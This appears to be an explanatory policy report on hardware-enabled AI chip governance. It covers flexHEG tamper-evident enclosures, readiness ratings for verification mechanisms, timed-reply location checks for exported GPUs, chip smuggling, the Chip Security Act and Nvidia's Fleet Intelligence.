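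| Function | Who may want it to fail | What present chips can support | What a hostile owner makes necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential evaluation | A developer that wants the questions, or an evaluator that wants the weights | Tests on a machine that both sides trust | An enclosure that erases secrets, if either side operates the machine |
| Reports of computation used | The developer | Domestic reporting with help from cloud providers | A tamper-evident enclosure and random inspections |
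| Key release with a regulator's approval | The host or customer | Control over guarded servers run by others | An enclosure that erases the weights |
| Expiring licences | The chip's owner | Commercial licensing, backed by contracts and courts | An enclosure that disables the chip |
| Limits on connections | The chip's owner | Rules that cloud providers enforce on their own networks | An enclosure that disables the chip, and encryption of every link |

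### The flexHEG design

The most detailed plan for chips that stay secure even against their owners is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. A small computer called the *guarantee processor* monitors the AI chip, and a sealed enclosure surrounds both of them and all their memory. The UK research agency ARIA commissioned the 2025 reports on it.

Petrie and Aarne favour placing the guarantee processor, or a buffer it can read, on the only path by which data enters and leaves the AI chip. The processor can then detect which chips exchange data, encrypt everything that leaves, and block work that breaks a rule. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's NVLink connections would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of the chip's computing power. The guarantee processor would have its own open-source design, so rival states could inspect the design and compare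 randomly selected chips with it. This is easier than inspecting a whole GPU, which is far more complex and contains its maker's trade secrets.

The chip maker could build the processor into future accelerators. It might be quicker to modify the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, much as Amazon uses special cards in its Nitro System. A processor plugged into an existing server would conflict with confidential computing, because Nvidia's confidential mode stops other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory. Nvidia would have to make an exception without creating a new way to steal the weights.

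The enclosure could contain a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if someone drills or cuts it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. When they detect a breach, the enclosure erases the secret keys and can also destroy the chip, for example with a surge from charged capacitors or by permanently altering thousands of tiny links in its circuits. False alarms would be expensive, since an owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 working ones a year at an annual false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely.

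Sealed units of this kind exist for small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. They know of no public break of any of them, but think a state could probably defeat even the best. AI chips are harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without leaving an opening for a probe. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but technicians couldn't open it to replace a failed part, so it would need spare chips inside. RAND's proposed SL5 device needs similar protection, so work on either would help the other.

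David Dalrymple, who devised flexHEG, originally imagined chips that enforced internationally agreed rules by themselves and reported nothing. He and his co-authors now consider this infeasible for early versions. A chip can't detect its user's intentions. If someone uses a model to search software for weaknesses, the computation looks the same whether the aim is to repair or exploit them. Early versions would probably also need occasional inspections, which require a register of who owns each chip and where it is.

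States could configure flexHEG to report on compliance without enforcing anything. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give governments no new power to coerce, whereas enforced rules would let whoever sets them control a great deal of computing very cheaply. States that wanted enforcement could require several governments to sign every change to the rules. They could also use binding commitments, in which an owner locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period and lets others verify this. Reporting looks like the better starting point for most purposes, since it is less open to abuse and needs only a tamper-evident enclosure.

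Even a perfect enclosure would leave ways to cheat. A developer could train several models separately, each below the limit, and combine them into a larger system that sends each question to the most suitable model. Each chip would run only an ordinary small model. Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to be less capable than a single large model, and suggest setting the limits lower to account for them.

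### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed 20 governance mechanisms and rated each by its most advanced publicly documented version, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some mechanisms received more than one rating because their simpler versions are easier to build.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, refusal of service by cloud providers |
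| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Registers of chips, customer identity checks, attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but lacks a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, flexHEG, off-switches, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Approval of training runs by several parties, limits on connections built into chips |

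These are one researcher's judgements from published work, and some are becoming outdated. Ansari rates attestation of AI workloads as "requires R&D" partly because confidential computing did not support several GPUs together, a point taken from the 2025 flexHEG report. Nvidia now protects eight Blackwell GPUs as a group, and the August 2026 pilot demonstrated a confidential evaluation with real secrets. The rating still seems right for large training runs, which use thousands of chips across many servers.

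The overall pattern is less likely to change soon. The mechanisms ready today mostly suit a regulator with power over companies in its own country. A treaty between rivals needs ways of counting chips, proving training and enforcing rules that work against a state, and these tools are the least developed. Ansari suggests aiming for the standard of nuclear inspections, where cheating should leave evidence that inspectors can find, instead of waiting for unbreakable hardware.

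Even this would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chip makers had started in October 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the biggest wave of data-centre construction. Firmware updates and modified network cards would be faster to deploy but easier to defeat.

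Until then, a developer can avoid the controls by using older chips. The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years also assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slows, old chips will make up a large share of the total for longer. Old chips also become more useful as training methods improve, because a developer needs less computation to train a model of a given ability. Registers and inspections could reveal large stockpiles, but Petrie and colleagues accept that some computing power will always escape control. They expect flexHEG to govern only the most computation-intensive models, and leave smaller threats to police and intelligence agencies.

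Governments can't wait indefinitely to require new features in advanced chips. They could cover nearly all of these chips because so few companies make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung and Intel well behind. But China is investing heavily in its own production, and a Chinese factory would have no reason to include a US-designed mechanism. Estimates of how soon China will catch up vary widely. If it does so before the hardware is developed and deployed, the mechanism would need China's agreement from the start, which would make an open design that both sides can inspect much more important.

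## Verifying the location of exported chips

A chip that can prove its identity to a model owner can also help a government find out where it is. Among the governmental uses of these features, this one is closest to becoming law. The United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the ban. But BIS has no reliable way to know where a chip ends up after its first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

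C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that tracks illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and companies with hidden owners. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes a typical scheme in which a shell company legally imports GPUs into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

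### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, has imported 10,000 GPUs, and a regulator wants evidence that they are still there. The regulator uses a *landmark*, a trusted server at a known location, in this case across the strait in Singapore.

1. The landmark sends a GPU a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The GPU signs the number with a key that only it holds, and sends it back.
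3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to one of the 10,000 GPUs.

No message travels faster than light, so a round trip of t seconds limits the distance d to

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the GPU is at most 1,500 km away. If the message travelled through optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is about 1,000 km.

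Singapore is about 2,000 km from the island of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, so a reply within 13 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and the mainland. A smuggler who moved the GPU to Shenzhen could leave a computer in Johor to receive the landmark's messages. But that computer doesn't have the GPU's key, so it would have to forward each message to Shenzhen. The distance is about 2,600 km each way, so the round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds.

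This method needs the chip's identity key but not its encrypted links or protected memory. A full attestation takes about a second, so timing it could only show that the chip is within about 150,000 km. The timed exchange therefore has to be very short, and even the time the chip spends signing adds to the estimated distance. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, with landmarks running on ordinary Google cloud servers.

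### Sources of error and ways to cheat

Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a chip usually looks further away than it is. Some systems correct for this by assuming a typical speed. For example, a regulator might assume that each millisecond of round trip corresponds to 50 km instead of the 100 km that fibre allows, so a 10-millisecond reply suggests a distance of 500 km. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* warns that an owner could beat the assumed speed by renting *dark fibre*, a private cable with no other traffic on it. In this example, the chip could then be almost 1,000 km away. A regulator can prevent this by assuming the speed of light in a vacuum, but then a 10-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

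IAPS estimates that locating a chip by its reply times is precise to between about 10 and 1,000 km. Each landmark's measurement gives a circle that must contain the chip, so using several landmarks can narrow the area. An owner can delay replies on purpose, but this only makes the circles larger. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a chip as possibly in a restricted country if its replies are too slow to rule that out. This would also put honest owners with poor connections under suspicion, so landmarks have to be close to the data centres they check.

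Sites near a border are the hardest to verify. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest authenticated satellite signals for such sites, though the owner would have to install antennas. Ordinary GPS is accurate to a few metres in good conditions, but its signals often don't reach inside a data centre, and IAPS says equipment costing about $200 can fake them.

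The most serious attack is to extract the chip's key. A smuggler with the key can put it in a device in Johor, which then responds to location checks in place of a GPU in Shenzhen. Researchers have extracted such keys from Intel processors, but no published attack has done so on Nvidia's GPUs. Each GPU has its own key, so hiding all 10,000 would take 10,000 extractions unless the smuggler found a flaw that exposed keys in bulk. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying GPUs by their physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

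### How it compares with inspections and declarations

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | A chip with a known key is within a certain distance | Works only once the chip is installed and connected |
| On-site inspection | The chip itself is in the building that day | Takes a lot of staff time, and the owner may refuse |
| Video inspection | What the owner's camera shows | The owner can stage the scene or fake the video with AI |
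| Company declarations | What a seller or owner claims | Claims may be false or out of date after a resale |
| Neighbouring machines vouch for one another | Machines sold together are still together | Doesn't show where they are |

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the last method. An owner could defeat it by moving the whole group of machines at once.

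Recent events show the limits of buyer declarations and inspections, the two conventional methods. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain in which the culprit was "our customers' customers' customer". In such a chain, a declaration by the first buyer is weak evidence of where the chips end up. Huang also testified that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, after Nvidia was unable to inspect some shipments. The blocked inspections gave Nvidia a reason to stop supplying chips, but didn't show where the chips were. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the Justice Department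 is still investigating.

Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timed replies reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and smuggling typically happens in transit. The first sign of a theft may therefore be that a chip never replies. To notice this, someone needs a register of every exported chip, with its intended location and the date by which it should first reply.

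A chip can also fail to reply for a legitimate reason. A landmark on the internet couldn't reach chips inside the isolated networks in the SL5 draft, so their owners would have to accept inspections or connect the network to an outside service. For ordinary sites, Avellar proposes starting with timed replies and sending inspectors when something looks wrong, since BIS has too few staff to visit every site.

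### CSET's findings on viability and cost

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, reaches a similar conclusion. It judges each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favours timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It finds timed replies more robust than video inspections, inventory software or sending chips in for examination. Timed replies also cost less than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows.

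CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, when it estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That seems inconsistent with another IAPS estimate, cited by Transformer, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers alone. Using existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, might explain some of the difference. If the system covers a million chips, even the highest figure comes to $12.50 a year per chip. The inspectors and investigators needed to act on leads would cost extra.

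CSET expects location verification to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but finds that its shortcomings limit its net value and have received too little attention. It doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that two-fifths of China's AI computing power comes from chips rented abroad, and a landmark would correctly report all of those chips as being in their permitted locations. A Commerce Department rule announced on 16 November 2026 addresses rentals separately by requiring a licence to rent Chinese companies more than roughly 200 of the most advanced Blackwell chips, or their equivalent. The rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States.

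If the government goes ahead, CSET recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first. After a trial period, BIS could either keep this flexibility or require the methods that worked best. One central body should keep track of where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. A third party certified by BIS should run the landmark servers, because a chip maker has a conflict of interest when it reports on its own customers.

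### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. It could also indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

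On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use the tool. It will verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to the Indian news agency IANS. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are where they should be. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise neoclouds that ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

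The requirement covers neoclouds, but not universities or shell companies that resell chips before anyone installs them. C4ADS found smuggling through both kinds of organisation.

Fleet Intelligence may rely on the attestation that Nvidia built for confidential computing, but press accounts of the November requirement don't explain how the tool identifies a chip or works out its location. Attestation would be the obvious choice, because the tool has to identify individual chips. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, one of the designers of flexHEG, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors.

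BIS should find out how the tool determines location before relying on its results. If the tool infers location from a customer's internet address, the customer can easily falsify it by routing traffic through another country. If it uses signed and timed replies, the customer would have to extract keys to do so. BIS should also ask who runs the servers, because Nvidia would have the conflict of interest that CSET warns about if it ran them.

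### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty rather than a supplier's policy. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored a House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covers chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, which contain high-performance AI chips. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

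The bill doesn't require a particular technology. The version Newsroom America describes allows inspections, company attestations or timed location signals. A company attestation here is a statement by the company, not a report signed by a chip. If the Commerce Department accepted these statements alone, companies could comply without using any feature of the chip, and the law might do little to stop smuggling. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* presents the flexibility as a strength, because companies can pick the method that suits them.

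The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate later added its own version to the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them.

As of 4 December 2026, the Act is close to passing but isn't law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites people familiar with the talks who say Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence package. Both houses still have to pass the package, as Congress has done every year for half a century. In its current form, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism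 for exported advanced AI chips.

The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would press US allies to restrict their exports of chipmaking equipment.

### The argument over feasibility

Sponsors of the Chip Security Act say that existing controls don't stop smuggling and that the technology to improve them already exists. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that China's AI capabilities still depend heavily on American technology and illicit purchases (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

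The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full technical review before any legislation. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, makes the related objection that the proposal doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips.

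Foster gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put none of this in writing and didn't respond to requests to confirm it. But less than three weeks later it announced it would require location checks from foreign neoclouds, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

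The association may still be partly right. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own announcement are strong evidence against "infeasible", but neither shows that location checks work on millions of chips whose owners want to deceive the regulator. "Untested" is therefore still a fair description of the hardest case. The original bill's 180-day deadline was also too short for major changes to a chip's design, which take two or three years. Only software that uses existing keys could realistically meet it, and IAPS thinks companies could deploy such software in as little as six months.

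### Location checks and kill switches

Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia in 2025 about the security of the H20, a less powerful chip it sold in China. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors and explained why it thought both were bad ideas. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, carries the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

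A *kill switch* lets someone else disable a chip remotely. A timed reply doesn't give anyone that power or reveal what the chip is computing. The bill also states that it doesn't require any mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). That clause doesn't forbid these mechanisms, although the CAIS Action Fund quotes it and claims that the bill does. A chip maker could still add one voluntarily, and another law could require one.

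The fear that tracking will lead to control has some basis. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before each chip could connect. Foreign customers may reasonably see the tracking bill as a step towards this one.

The clause also limits enforcement. A smuggled chip will keep working at full speed in China even after landmarks detect that it is missing. The government can investigate the buyer and block further sales, but it can't recover the computing power without recovering the chip.

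### What location checks do to demand

Nvidia worries that it will lose market share if overseas customers distrust its chips. Transformer describes a version of this argument in which mandatory tracking drives foreign governments towards suppliers such as Huawei. The opposite argument is that a government will permit more sales if it can check where the chips go. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable verification could let chip makers sell to more customers, or at least make governments less likely to extend export controls to more countries. They add that regulators might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls.

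The evidence for customer distrust comes mainly from China and is hard to interpret. China raised questions about the H20 after Congress had started to consider tracking, but it also wants its companies to buy domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that Chinese authorities discourage purchases of American chips but often ignore the black market, and that they made official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. Chinese buyers evidently still want American chips, but this doesn't show that they would accept tracking, because nobody is successfully tracking the smuggled ones.

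Some evidence suggests that buyers outside China accept conditions in exchange for access. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* describes the 2025 agreements that opened the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to large chip exports. Selected users there had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. These requirements differ from location checks by the chip itself, but they show that two wealthy buyers preferred supervised access to none.

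The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have provided a more direct test, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* explains that the rule made one kind of export authorisation depend on the buyer's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the intended country, and named timed replies as a possible method.

Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs when Nvidia announced that it would become compulsory for foreign neoclouds, so some customers must have been willing to install it. They may have wanted it for performance monitoring, though, and Nvidia hasn't said how many of those GPUs are outside the United States.

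For buyers outside China, access probably matters more than distrust for now, because they have few good alternatives to Nvidia. This could change if Huawei's chips improve or if Congress passes a law like the one Foster plans. The November rule also gives buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia a new reason to accept location checks, because they now need a US licence for advanced chips. If BIS approved applications faster for companies with verified chips, verification would have commercial value, which a provider could measure by comparing the extra sales with the contracts it lost to suppliers of untracked chips.

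The effect on model owners also depends on how Nvidia builds the tool. A short signed reply doesn't expose any weights, but software that collects data about a GPU and sends it to an outside server is one more program that could contain a bug. A company that rents from a foreign neocloud should ask whether Fleet Intelligence runs inside the TEE, what data it sends out, and whether the attestation report covers it.
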